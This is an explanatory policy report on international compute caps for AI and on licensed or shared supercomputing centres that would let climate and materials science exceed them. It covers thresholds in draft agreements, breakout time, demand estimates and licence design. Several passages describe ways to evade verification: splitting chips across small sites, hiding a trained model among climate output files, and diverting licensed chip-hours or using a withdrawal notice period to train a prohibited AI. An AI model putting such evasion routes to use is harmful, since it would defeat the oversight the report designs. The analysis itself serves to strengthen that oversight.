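# Exemptions and Shared International Supercomputing Centres for Science Under Compute Caps

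## Compute caps and the science they would restrict

A compute cap is an agreed limit on computing for artificial intelligence. Advocates want to keep any company or state from quickly training an AI more powerful than today's, which they fear could end in catastrophe. They would limit computing power because the largest training runs need a great deal of it and big machines are hard to hide. No such cap is in force as of December 2026, but several draft agreements contain one. The broader drafts would also cover the supercomputers that simulate the climate, new materials and the plasma in fusion reactors, because those machines use much the same parts as an AI data centre.

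One remedy is an exempt centre, an inspected computing facility licensed to exceed the cap for approved purposes. If several states own and govern it together, as European states do with the physics laboratory CERN, it is a shared international centre. Both kinds carry a risk, because a machine fast enough for a large climate simulation may also be fast enough to train a prohibited AI.

### Why simulation and AI training need the same network

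The size of a calculation is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each operation is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Hardware capacity can be measured against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent is that much capacity from any make of chip. A cluster is a set of chips networked to work together on one task, and the interconnect is the network that carries data between them.

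A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and gives each processor a block of them. To move a cell forward by one time step, the processor needs the current values in the neighbouring cells, and at the edge of its block those values sit on another processor. So all the processors swap their boundary values, compute a step, and swap again. A cubic block with n cells along each side has n³ cells to compute and about 6n² on its faces to exchange. If researchers spread the same grid over eight times as many processors, each processor has an eighth of the arithmetic but still a quarter of the boundary data. Communication therefore takes up a growing share of the time as the machine gets bigger, and a slow network can cancel the benefit of the extra chips. This is tightly coupled science. (A study that consists of hundreds of separate small simulations does not have this problem.)

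Training an AI involves a similar exchange. In the most common arrangement, many chips hold copies of one model, and each copy works through different data. Each copy computes a gradient, a list with one proposed adjustment for every parameter in the model, and the chips must average their gradients before they take the next step. A gradient for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it once takes 64 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits per second and 4 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second. A training run has many thousands of such steps. Developers can exchange less data or exchange it less often, with some loss of efficiency, but they still normally use a fast interconnect to train large models.

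A limit on interconnect bandwidth that makes training impractical will therefore hurt simulation too. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call this bandwidth crucial for large distributed training clusters, but consider it too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause. They prefer a simple count of FLOP or FLOP/s. Their plan still includes limited interconnection as a feature built into the hardware.

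### Three kinds of cap

Proposals differ in what they limit, and for a physicist with a simulation to run the difference is large.

A hard limit on hardware forbids any cluster above a certain size, or any link above a certain speed, whether the machine is running a plasma simulation or an AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and for ways of verifying them. Its table of thresholds lists a prohibition above 10^19 FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 H100s, for *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in April 2025. Five of the eight proposals restrict the bandwidth or delay of links between chips.

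Declaration and monitoring rules do not limit the size of a cluster. The owner reports every machine above some threshold, and inspectors check what it runs. Researchers lose some privacy and convenience but keep their computer.

The remaining kind of cap limits the FLOP in one training run. A simulation trains nothing, so it can use any number of operations without breaking the rule. The rule does cover a meteorologist who trains a large enough neural network to forecast the weather. Inspectors still have to tell training from simulation, so drafts with a FLOP limit usually also require monitoring.

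Total operations equal rate multiplied by duration, so even a small cluster can exceed a FLOP limit if it runs for long enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also distinguishes FLOP caps from hardware caps, and considers a variant in which each developer has a budget of operations that resets at intervals. It focuses on the possibility that caps slow the discovery of better training methods. If past trends continue, the median innovation in training methods will need hardware of around 1,000 H100s by 2028. A scientific centre could easily be that large, so its inspectors would have to look out for modest experiments in AI methods as well as for one enormous training run.

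### The MIRI draft

This report uses as its running example a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes superhuman AI built with present methods is likely to end in catastrophe. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025 and has since revised it. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would handle day-to-day inspections.

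The draft's central hardware term is the "covered chip cluster", which means any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity (15,824 trillion FLOP/s) or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a task together over any network. Exceeding 25 gigabits per second does not break a rule, because the figure is only used to decide which chips count as one cluster.

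MIRI added the memory test in April 2026 to close a loophole. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that an evader could have split thousands of chips into small groups, each below the reporting threshold, and trained one model across them over ordinary internet connections. The draft already made this illegal, but finding a single group would not have proved much. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes equals the memory of 16 H100s. Eight chips with twice as much memory each would reach the same limit, so an evader using them could place fewer at each site. In MIRI's simulations, the test nearly doubles the evader's costs and requires five times as many sites. For scientists, the change means that a machine with a lot of memory comes under the rules sooner than it would based on speed alone.

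Three further thresholds apply to training:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand and obtain approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is illegal. This is further training of a model that already exists, and any model from before the agreement falls under it.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal, apart from carve-outs that the technical body may grant.

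The cluster threshold fits these numbers. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s pass 10^24 in 28 hours, so a large cluster needs close monitoring even if its owner has never trained a model.

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. National supercomputers far exceed that threshold. The draft's examples of covered clusters range from three eight-chip servers in one building to "every supercomputer".

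Under the MIRI draft, however, a covered supercomputer may be any size and may stay where it is, with its present owner, if the owner declares it and allows monitoring. Most simulation therefore needs no exemption from a size limit. The draft also expressly permits AI research for particular applications, including climate modelling and materials science.

Two of the draft's provisions could still affect scientists. The technical body may restrict the bandwidth and delay between chips to prevent the training of new AI models while allowing finished ones to run, which would also slow tightly coupled simulations. And if inspectors cannot establish what a set of AI hardware is doing, the owner must switch it off. The draft's carve-outs do not obviously help with either provision, since they concern AI training runs and not network speed. An exemption matters most under a hard cap, where the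 machine could not exist without one, but under monitoring rules like these it also matters wherever the monitor may slow the connections between chips.

### Other proposals

Other drafts go back to 2023. *Taking control* (2023) called for a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, enforced by a multinational institution. Miotti and Akash Wasil put the idea into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Their treaty would ban developing, possessing or using AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and require regulation above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. A conference in Geneva would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year. The treaty counts 32-bit operations, whereas MIRI counts in 16-bit terms, so their 10^24 limits are not quite the same.

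The physicist Anthony Aguirre published a more permissive scheme in 2025. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. It also proposes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast a finished AI runs, not on the size of a cluster. Clusters with fast links and more than 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

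| Proposal | Date | Limit on training | Rule for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 2023 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation above 10^21 | States report large concentrations of advanced chips |
| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | Ban above 10^27; registration above 10^25 | Remote permission for fast-linked clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten list it | April 2025 | Ban above 10^27; licence above 10^25 | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s; licence above 10^17 |
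| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | Ceiling of 10^25 | Limits on operations and links within the hardware; chips that work only in fixed sets |
| MIRI draft | November 2025, later revised | Ban above 10^24 (10^23 for post-training); approval above 10^22 | Declaration and monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB |

Existing laws have used FLOP thresholds only to trigger duties, not to ban building large computers. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold above which models receive extra scrutiny, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to register models above 10^26 FLOP. MIRI concedes that the political will for its proposed agreement does not yet exist.

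### Breakout and reassembly

Breakout is a state's decision, open or secret, to abandon the limits and train a prohibited AI. Breakout time runs from that decision to the finished model, and it is roughly the time other states have to notice and respond. Part of it is reassembly time, which the state needs to turn capped or dispersed chips back into a cluster fit for frontier training, the training of the most capable models. The rest is mostly the training run itself:

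breakout time ≈ reassembly time + C / (N × r × u)

C is the number of operations the model requires, N the number of chips, r the peak rate of one chip, and u the fraction of that peak the run achieves. Under the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100s take about 117 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that a state under a hard cap needs 180 days to gather and connect those chips. Its breakout time is then about 297 days. A state that already hosts an exempt centre of the same size can skip that step and finish in about 117 days. The formula leaves out the time needed to prepare data and software, which the state might do in secret beforehand.

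An exemption therefore weakens safety most under the kind of cap that makes it most necessary. A hard cap improves safety by lengthening the time needed to reassemble big clusters, and every exempt centre shortens that time. The MIRI draft leaves the big clusters intact, so one more fast machine changes rather little. MIRI's team acknowledges that breakout could be quick in a world full of working AI chips, and that without chips or factories a state might need a decade or more. They accept the shorter time to keep the chips' benefits, and rely on verification and on states' willingness to enforce the agreement.

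Breakout time also changes as hardware improves. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries and finds that as available computing grows, a secret project catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time for a response. In one worked example, cooperation is supportable only through month 18.9. The model does not cover scientific centres, but an exempt centre that replaced its chips every few years would add to the growth Gan describes, so a licence that was harmless when states granted it might not stay harmless.

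Exempt centres are in one respect easier to police than scattered chips, because their locations are known. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can mostly find undisguised facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They are more confident about stopping misuse at declared sites, where an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. Their analysis is purely technical and does not address sovereignty, although a government that had decided to break the caps would presumably block access to the power switch.

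### Three remedies

Licensing national centres is the remedy that would disrupt existing institutions least. A state keeps its supercomputer on its own soil, with its own staff, and an international body permits it to exceed the cap for approved science. But the state also controls the building, so it could misuse the supercomputer without anyone else's cooperation.

Several states own and manage a shared international centre. Secret misuse should be harder because staff from different countries work in the machine room, although the centre must still be in one state's territory. The early cap proposals already included multinational bodies, but these were meant for AI research. The institution in *Taking control* would study how to control advanced AI, and the agency in Miotti's treaty would research highly powerful systems itself. A shared science centre, by contrast, would have one of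 the world's larger computers and could use it for any work except frontier AI.

The third remedy needs no licence, because it excludes hardware unsuited to AI from the cap. Simulations commonly use 64-bit numbers, while AI training gets by with 16 bits or fewer, so a machine could in principle run simulations well but train AI poorly. However, MIRI's team admits that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and its definition includes hardware that somebody could effectively repurpose. It then relies on a limit on total capacity, which a large enough machine made of ordinary processors can also exceed. Koopmanschap and Barten confine their analysis to AI accelerators and leave open whether general-purpose processors and consumer graphics chips could also be used to break an agreement.

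## What an exemption would save researchers

The saving is the extra science that an exempt centre makes possible, less the trouble of using it:

saving = results with the exempt centre − results under the cap alone − added costs

Supercomputing centres usually measure their output in node-hours. A node is one server, often with four accelerator chips, and a node-hour is one node working for an hour. The number of simulations finished, and the days they took, are a better measure of what an exemption would save researchers, because a simulation spread over more chips needs more node-hours to reach the same result.

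The comparison also has to account for what the same hardware could do without an exemption. The owner of a large machine could split it into clusters of legal size and run smaller jobs on them. A study made up of a thousand separate small simulations would therefore gain almost nothing from an exemption, however many chips it used in total.

An exemption would not help with jobs that fit under the cap. It would save researchers time on jobs that the cap would slow down. For jobs that could not run at all under the cap, it would give researchers the results they could not have got from a cruder simulation.

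The size of each group depends on the cap, which varies widely between drafts. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is at the low end, with a line of 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB. It applies the chip limit only outside monitored facilities, but a stricter treaty could impose both limits on everyone. *A Narrow Path* sets its line at roughly 10,000 H100s, about 625 times as high.

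### A 1 km climate model

The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so a global grid of 1 km cells has about 510 million columns. Suppose the model has 90 levels and stores 20 variables in each cell (temperature, wind, humidity and so on) as 8-byte numbers. Its state, meaning all the values it must hold at one moment, is then:

510,000,000 × 90 × 20 × 8 bytes ≈ 7.3 TB

That is nearly six times the 1,280 GB line. Using 4-byte numbers halves the size of the state but reduces precision, and the result is still almost three times the line. Coarser grids help more, because doubling the width of a cell divides the number of columns by four. The state drops below the line at a spacing of about 2.4 km with 8-byte numbers and 1.7 km with 4-byte numbers.

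| Grid spacing | State, 8-byte numbers | State, 4-byte numbers | Memory for a real run, scaled from ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 7.3 TB (5.7 times the line) | 3.7 TB (2.9 times) | 307 TB |
| 2 km | 1.8 TB (1.4 times) | 0.92 TB (0.7 times) | 77 TB |
| 5 km | 0.29 TB (0.2 times) | 0.15 TB (0.1 times) | 12 TB |
| 10 km | 0.07 TB (0.06 times) | 0.04 TB (0.03 times) | 3 TB |

The last column is there because a real model needs far more memory than its state alone takes up. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of the weather and climate model ICON at 1.25 km that included the atmosphere, land, ocean and carbon cycle. ICON's state takes about 8.8 TB, close to the estimate above. But the smallest set of chips that could hold the run was 2,048 "superchips", each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the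 H100's generation and 96 GB of fast memory. Together they have 197 TB of that memory, more than 20 times the state. A running model also needs space for intermediate results and for copies of neighbouring cells. The true minimum may be somewhat lower, since the team probably did not try every number of chips. Even if the ratio of memory to state were half as large, a 10 km version of ICON would need more than 1,280 GB.

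So under the low line, a climate scientist would have to fall back on a grid of perhaps 15 km or coarser, losing accuracy as well as detail. A 1 km model can directly compute the rising air that produces thunderstorms, whereas Klocke and colleagues point out that a 40 km model must represent many such processes statistically. Errors in those statistical rules affect the model's rainfall and, through it, the plants and the carbon cycle.

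Under the higher cap, the same model could still run, but more slowly. ICON simulated 32.7 days per day on 2,048 superchips of Alps, a Swiss machine, and 91.8 on 8,192. On 20,480 superchips of JUPITER, in Germany, it reached 145.7. Each superchip counts as about one H100-equivalent, so a cap of 10,000 would allow both Alps runs and forbid the largest JUPITER run. Simulating 30 years would take 119 days at the faster Alps speed and 75 at the JUPITER speed, so an exemption would save 44 days.

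### What the exemption costs its users

Those 44 days don't include the wait for access to the machine. The US Department of Energy allocates 60 percent of the time on its largest science computers, at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, through a programme called INCITE. For 2027 projects, INCITE accepted applications from 8 April to 15 June 2026 and planned to announce awards in November, so a team waits more than six months between the deadline and its first run. Each participating institution must also sign a user agreement, and the project leader must file periodic reports. Access is faster through EuroHPC JU, the body through which European states buy supercomputers together. Its regular scheme allows at most four months from the cut-off date to the start of access.

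Admitted users then have to queue. NERSC is a Department of Energy computing centre in Berkeley, and its *NUG Metrics 2022* (2022) recorded a 21-day backlog of jobs for the CPU nodes of its main machine, Perlmutter.

Researchers already face most of this delay without a cap, so only the extra delay counts against the exemption. Suppose getting into the exempt centre takes 90 days longer than getting time on a legal machine with 8,192 chips. A team that needs a single 30-year simulation would finish sooner on the legal machine, but a team that needs to run three in sequence would finish about six weeks sooner at the exempt centre. Long awards therefore matter a good deal, and INCITE grants them for up to three years.

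Nobody has run an exempt centre, so any estimate of the delay from inspection is a guess. If inspectors took a week to clear each job, they would add about a tenth to the time needed for a 75-day simulation. A week's wait would be out of all proportion for a one-hour job, which is a reason to keep small jobs out of exempt centres.

The loss of a local machine could be more serious. A government might close its national supercomputer to pay for a share in a central one, and scientists with middle-sized jobs would then have to apply abroad for computing they used to have at home. They would also have to move their data. The restart files of the 1.25 km ICON run, which record the model's state at one moment, total about 17.5 TB and would take about four hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Scientists could tolerate that wait for one snapshot but not for hundreds.

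### How much computing goes to very large jobs

Most supercomputer jobs are small. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues, 2026) covers 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter's accelerator nodes in March 2025, excluding very short jobs and staff tests. Of these, 85 percent used a single node with four Nvidia A100 chips. Most of these chips have 40 GB of memory each, so a job could use eight such nodes before reaching the lowest line of 1,280 GB. At least 85 percent of the jobs, by job count, would therefore fit under even that line.

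Measured by computing time, the result is nearly the opposite. *NERSC-10 Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2020) has the best breakdown, but it uses old data, from 2018, when NERSC's machines had only ordinary processors. Jobs on fewer than 16 nodes took about 24 percent of the node-hours, and jobs on 1,024 nodes or more took 25 percent.

The Department of Energy also asks its largest centres to track "capability" jobs, which use at least a fifth of the machine. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for Oak Ridge, and ALCF, the computing centre at Argonne, gives its own.

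| Machine and year | Jobs counted | Share of computing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (Oak Ridge), 2024 | At least 20% of nodes | 57.55% (79.08% in 2023) | Abraham and colleagues |
| Summit (Oak Ridge), 2024 | At least 20% of nodes | 36.94% (56.51% in 2023) | Abraham and colleagues |
| Polaris (Argonne), 2024, INCITE projects | At least 99 nodes, or 20% | 61.4% | ALCF |
| Polaris (Argonne), 2024, INCITE projects | At least 297 nodes, or 60% | 11.3% | ALCF |
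| NERSC machines, 2018 | At least 4,096 nodes | 11% | Austin and colleagues |

These node counts must be converted to chips before they can be compared with a cap. OSTI's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* lists about 9,400 nodes with four AMD accelerators each. At the accelerators' rated 16-bit speed of 383 trillion operations per second, all of Frontier equals about 14,600 H100-equivalents, and a fifth of it equals about 2,900. A capability job on Frontier is therefore far above the lower threshold, but it is legal under a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents unless it uses more than about two-thirds of the machine. All of Polaris, which has 2,240 older chips, fits under that cap.

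These percentages overstate need, because the centres reward size. Oak Ridge had a target of 35 percent for Frontier in 2024 and gives capability jobs high priority in the queue. At NERSC, as Hartman-Baker (2024), in *Big Jobs Discount, Retroactive to January Now on Perlmutter*, announced, jobs on 128 or more accelerator nodes paid half price that year. Summit had no target in 2024, its last year, and its share of capability work was much lower than Frontier's. (Its mix of projects had also changed, so the missing target may explain only part of the difference.)

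Large jobs also do not always use their chips well. On Perlmutter, jobs with 33 to 512 chips had the highest average chip activity, at 47 to 48 percent. In larger jobs the median fell to around 20 percent, and Cankur and colleagues suspect that the chips were waiting for one another. Some users running these larger jobs could probably give up half their chips and lose much less than half their speed.

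Still, some simulations need nearly all of a supercomputer. Abraham and colleagues include a NASA simulation of flow at 1.4 times the speed of sound, which used a mesh of 33 billion elements and ran on 33,880 accelerators, or 90 percent of Frontier. ALCF (2025) describes simulations of light striking quantum materials with more than a trillion atoms, run on Argonne's Aurora. Storing just the position and velocity of a trillion atoms takes 48 TB in 8-byte numbers, so a 1,280 GB cap would rule out this work in anything like its present form.

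Demand for such machines already exceeds supply. For 2026, INCITE (2025) received 143 proposals asking for more than 141 million node-hours across Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, and accepted 75. Berkeley Lab reported that requests for 2020 were more than three times the available computing time. In 2024, Frontier was in use for 87 percent of its available node-hours and Polaris for 95 percent. Researchers would probably have to wait for time at an exempt centre from the day it opened.

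European figures are harder to use. EuroHPC's Extreme Scale call covers four machines and is for projects that can justify extremely large allocations. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale Access call* lists two cut-off dates for 2026, in April and October. Across all its schemes, EuroHPC awarded more than 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects over five years, an average of about 62,000 each (EuroHPC JU, 2025). INCITE expects to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per project. Nodes differ between machines, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the European projects are modest in size.

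### How many centres would be enough

A rough estimate needs the yearly demand for large-scale computing (D), the share of it that requires an exemption (s), and the yearly output of one centre (K):

number of centres ≈ D × s / K

Frontier delivered 72 million node-hours in 2024, which can serve as K. INCITE's requests for 2026 and an average year of EuroHPC awards add up to about 170 million node-hours. Doubling that to allow for China, Japan and the programmes left out gives a D of 340 million. The doubling is a guess, and the sum treats all nodes as equal although they differ.

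For a cap of 10,000 H100s, s is perhaps 11 percent, which is the share of time that went to jobs using most of Polaris and to the largest jobs at NERSC in 2018. Researchers would then need about half a centre, so one the size of Frontier would be enough. For a hard cap of 16 H100s, s is at least 75 percent and may be close to 100, because INCITE applicants must already show that they need a leading machine. Researchers would then need four or five centres.

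The figure for the strict cap is more likely to be too low than too high. It omits university clusters with 50 or 500 chips, which are too small to appear in these statistics but would be illegal under that cap. It could still be too high, because applicants may ask for more time than they need, and some of that time is for AI work that an exempt centre might have to refuse. Of the ten awards INCITE highlighted for 2026, five mention machine learning, foundation models or similar methods. One of the five is for a million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models for materials.

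One centre can serve a great many people. NERSC had nearly 4,300 active users and over 850 projects in 2018.

### Whether researchers could manage without one

A sceptic might answer that scientists have always complained about their computers and always found ways to work within their limits. The Oak Ridge centre (OLCF, 2026) reports, for example, that around 2006 researchers at the University of Illinois needed 256 nodes of a supercomputer to simulate a complete virus, with slightly more than a million atoms. The same simulation now runs routinely on one node of Frontier, and would be legal under any of the proposed caps.

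Much of that progress came from faster chips, however, and under a compute cap faster chips don't give a laboratory at the limit any more computing power. If the limit is 16 H100-equivalents and the next chip is twice as fast, the laboratory is allowed only half as many. Its electricity bill falls, but it can run bigger simulations only if its software improves.

Better software can save a lot of computing time. Klocke and colleagues made ICON's land and vegetation components 8 to 10 times faster by changing how the program launches its many small calculations. They also moved the ocean component onto ordinary processors that would otherwise have been idle. But these changes do little to reduce memory use. Switching from 8-byte to 4-byte numbers does save memory, but researchers can do it only once. Faster arithmetic would not help most users much either. Memory speed was the bottleneck in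 81 percent of jobs on Perlmutter.

AI emulators, which learn to imitate a simulation and then run with little compute, are another possible substitute. Abraham and colleagues describe a climate emulator from a team led by KAUST, a Saudi university. The team developed it on the Frontier and Summit supercomputers, so in this case the substitute itself depended on large machines.

Climate models can also run on ordinary processors (CPUs), which a cap on AI chips alone would not restrict. ICON's developers first reported that the model could simulate 20 days per day at a grid spacing of 2.5 km on 600 CPU nodes. Halving the spacing takes about eight times the computation, so at 1.25 km the same machine would simulate 2.5 days per day and need nearly five months for each simulated year. More nodes would shorten that time but draw more power. In a test at 10 km, CPUs drew 4.4 times as much power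 as accelerators to finish in the same time.

Running simulations more slowly on fewer chips is the most convincing of the alternatives, at least under a high cap. ICON needed less than half as much chip time per simulated year on 2,048 superchips as on 20,480, so the slower run also used chip time more efficiently. Researchers are used to running jobs in instalments. At NERSC in 2018, a quarter of all node-hours went to jobs that ran until they hit the time limit, and many of these seem to have saved their state and resumed later. 10,000 H100s have about 800 TB of fast memory, four times what the 1.25 km run occupied in its smallest configuration. For most simulations, an exemption from such a cap would save weeks or months, which matters most when results are needed by a deadline, as in storm forecasting.

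Researchers limited to 16 H100s could not get around the cap by running a simulation for longer. The chips' combined 1,280 GB of memory is not quite an absolute limit, because a team could keep part of the model in ordinary memory or on disk. But if ICON's speed fell in proportion to the number of chips, 16 of them would simulate only about a quarter of a day at 1.25 km for each day of computing, and a 30-year simulation would take 117 years.

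## How a licence to exceed the cap would work

Under a strict cap, some simulations could run only at a centre licensed to exceed it. The draft agreements contain little about such licences. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four require an authority to approve training runs in advance, and two require developers or users to hold a licence. Those rules concern people who train AI, so anyone drafting a licence for simulations would have to borrow from them, from export controls and from older treaties.

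### From application to renewal

The 30-year ICON climate simulation at a grid spacing of 1.25 km would occupy 20,480 superchips for 75 days, or about 37 million chip-hours. To run it, the scientists would apply to the centre, which would probably choose between projects by peer review. The centre would need its own licence from an international body. Under an arms-control treaty, the government usually handles that application because governments sign the treaty. Export rules deal with companies instead. The AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule of January 2025 that the government later dropped, had the owner of the chips apply and required a separate authorisation for the operator if that was a different company. An exempt centre should probably follow the same practice, since one organisation may own the machine while another controls access to it.

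The application has to describe the work. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues lists detailed requirements for AI training. Above 10^22 FLOP, the state must provide all the training code and data and an estimate of the number of operations. Staff of the Coalition Technical Body see the data under supervision, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. The technical body also approves in advance some small changes that the developer may make during the run. Scientists would need that provision too, because they often find a bug or shorten the time step during a simulation.

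For a simulation, the declaration would cover the program, the input data, the number of chips, the chip-hours, the numerical precision and the outputs. Climate models mostly use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, so a long job in 8-bit arithmetic would need explaining. Outputs are harder to use because an AI model with 100 billion parameters takes up only about a hundredth as much space as the restart files of the 1.25 km ICON run. Someone could hide a finished AI model in a folder of climate data, and inspectors who only looked at file sizes would miss it.

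Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese inspectors at a large training run must both approve it in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. For a carve-out, the Director-General of the technical body instead decides which activities are safe, and the decision stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. Article IV, which contains these rules, sets no deadline for either decision, so a French team could wait indefinitely while the United States and China argued about something else. France would have no vote, because the draft's Executive Council starts with only those two countries as members. A deadline would help, and the American export rule set a target of 30 days for decisions on one class of operators.

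A licence could limit the chips in use at one time, the chip-hours in a year, or the FLOP spent on training. Centres already count chip-hours, so that limit would be the easiest to apply, but it is a weak safeguard because a legitimate simulation can need enough computing to train a very large AI. If someone diverted the climate project's 37 million chip-hours to training, and each superchip performed like an H100 running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, the training run would use 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 130 times the MIRI limit.

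The licence also needs conditions on use, such as approved programs, job monitoring and inspectors on site. The MIRI draft lets the technical body restrict the speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision of chips, and the links between them. Limiting precision would do the least harm to many simulations, but limiting the links would defeat the purpose of an exempt centre. The draft also requires governments to update their register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

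A licence that expires unless renewed is safer than one that lasts until revoked. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) finds that fixed time limits on whole agreements are easy to verify and well supported by precedent, though companies can prepare for the expiry date and lobby around it. There is a further reason to keep a licence short if it permits some AI training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, the training allowance in a three-year licence would, by the end, be equivalent to an allowance 27 times as large at the start. Their draft would restrict the research behind the trend, so the real figure should be lower, but states would still be wise to review any training allowance every year.

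Withdrawing a licence has to be faster than renewing one. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can pause a training run if the model shows worrying abilities, and in an emergency the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days. A licence should also lapse on the day its host state announces that it is leaving the agreement, because the host could otherwise complete a large training run during the notice period. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. But a host that already had 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 117 days, just within that period.

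### A licence for a facility, a project or a job

A facility licence covers a building and the machine inside it. The international body approves the facility once, perhaps for several years, and the centre can then accept any scientific project that fits the licence's terms. This is the easiest arrangement for researchers, but the body learns little about what they do with the machine unless it also monitors them.

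A project licence covers one team's work for a fixed period and sets a compute budget, which fits the way scientists already obtain time on large computers. INCITE accepted 75 proposals for 2026, and a committee could read that many applications properly. The weaknesses are that a project's plans change and that two or three teams could pool their budgets by training the same model in turn.

A job licence covers a single run and gives the closest control, but checking every job would take too many inspectors. If an inspector spent an hour on each of the roughly 76,000 jobs that Perlmutter's accelerator nodes ran in one month, the centre would need about 470 inspectors. Checking only the jobs that used more than one node would still take about 70. Individual approval is therefore practical only for exceptional jobs, and the MIRI draft uses it in roughly that way, for training runs above 10^22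 FLOP.

The three kinds of licence work best together. The facility licence would fix the size of the machine and the total computation it could do each year, and the project licence would give each team a share of that total. Inspectors would approve a job individually only if it trained a large model or needed most of the chips. A small job would then need no more paperwork than it does at an ordinary centre.

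### Putting a cap on the exemption

The MIRI carve-outs may allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe. Article IV does not limit how far a carve-out may exceed 10^24 FLOP, how many carve-outs may exist at once or how long each lasts. The veto is therefore the main constraint. It could be a strong one if the two governments distrust each other, but they could also agree to approve each other's preferred projects.

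The AI Diffusion Framework capped its exemptions, though generously. The Biden administration published the rule to control where advanced AI chips went, and AGORA's archive of AI laws reproduces the text as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Eighteen close partners of the United States could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores 15,824, so each country could buy about 50,000 of them. Countries that gave the US government certain assurances could get up to twice as much.

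Chips held by vetted data-centre operators did not count towards this cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company with approval for one country could hold about 40,000 H100s there in early 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, which is more than six times the cap for the whole country.

Companies based in the United States or a partner country could apply for a global approval, which let them place up to 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the partner countries, with at most 7 percent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power at home. For a company with a million H100s, 7 percent is 70,000, which again exceeds the country cap. Because the percentages did not limit a company's total number of chips, the allowance grew whenever the company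 bought more for its data centres at home.

Some of the conditions would suit an exempt centre. Operators had to report their chips twice a year, keep records for five years and let officials audit them, and they could lose their status if they failed to comply. Without special permission, they could not train the most advanced closed models outside the partner countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold for those models as 10^26 operations. Operators could fine-tune such a model with at most 25 percent of the operations used to train it originally.

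The rule also let small customers buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. This limit applied to the combined shipments to the same ultimate parent company, whichever exporter sent them, so a buyer could not multiply the allowance by setting up subsidiaries. A compute agreement would need a similar provision to stop a state from splitting one oversized project among several research institutes.

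Nobody found out how well these limits would work. The main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

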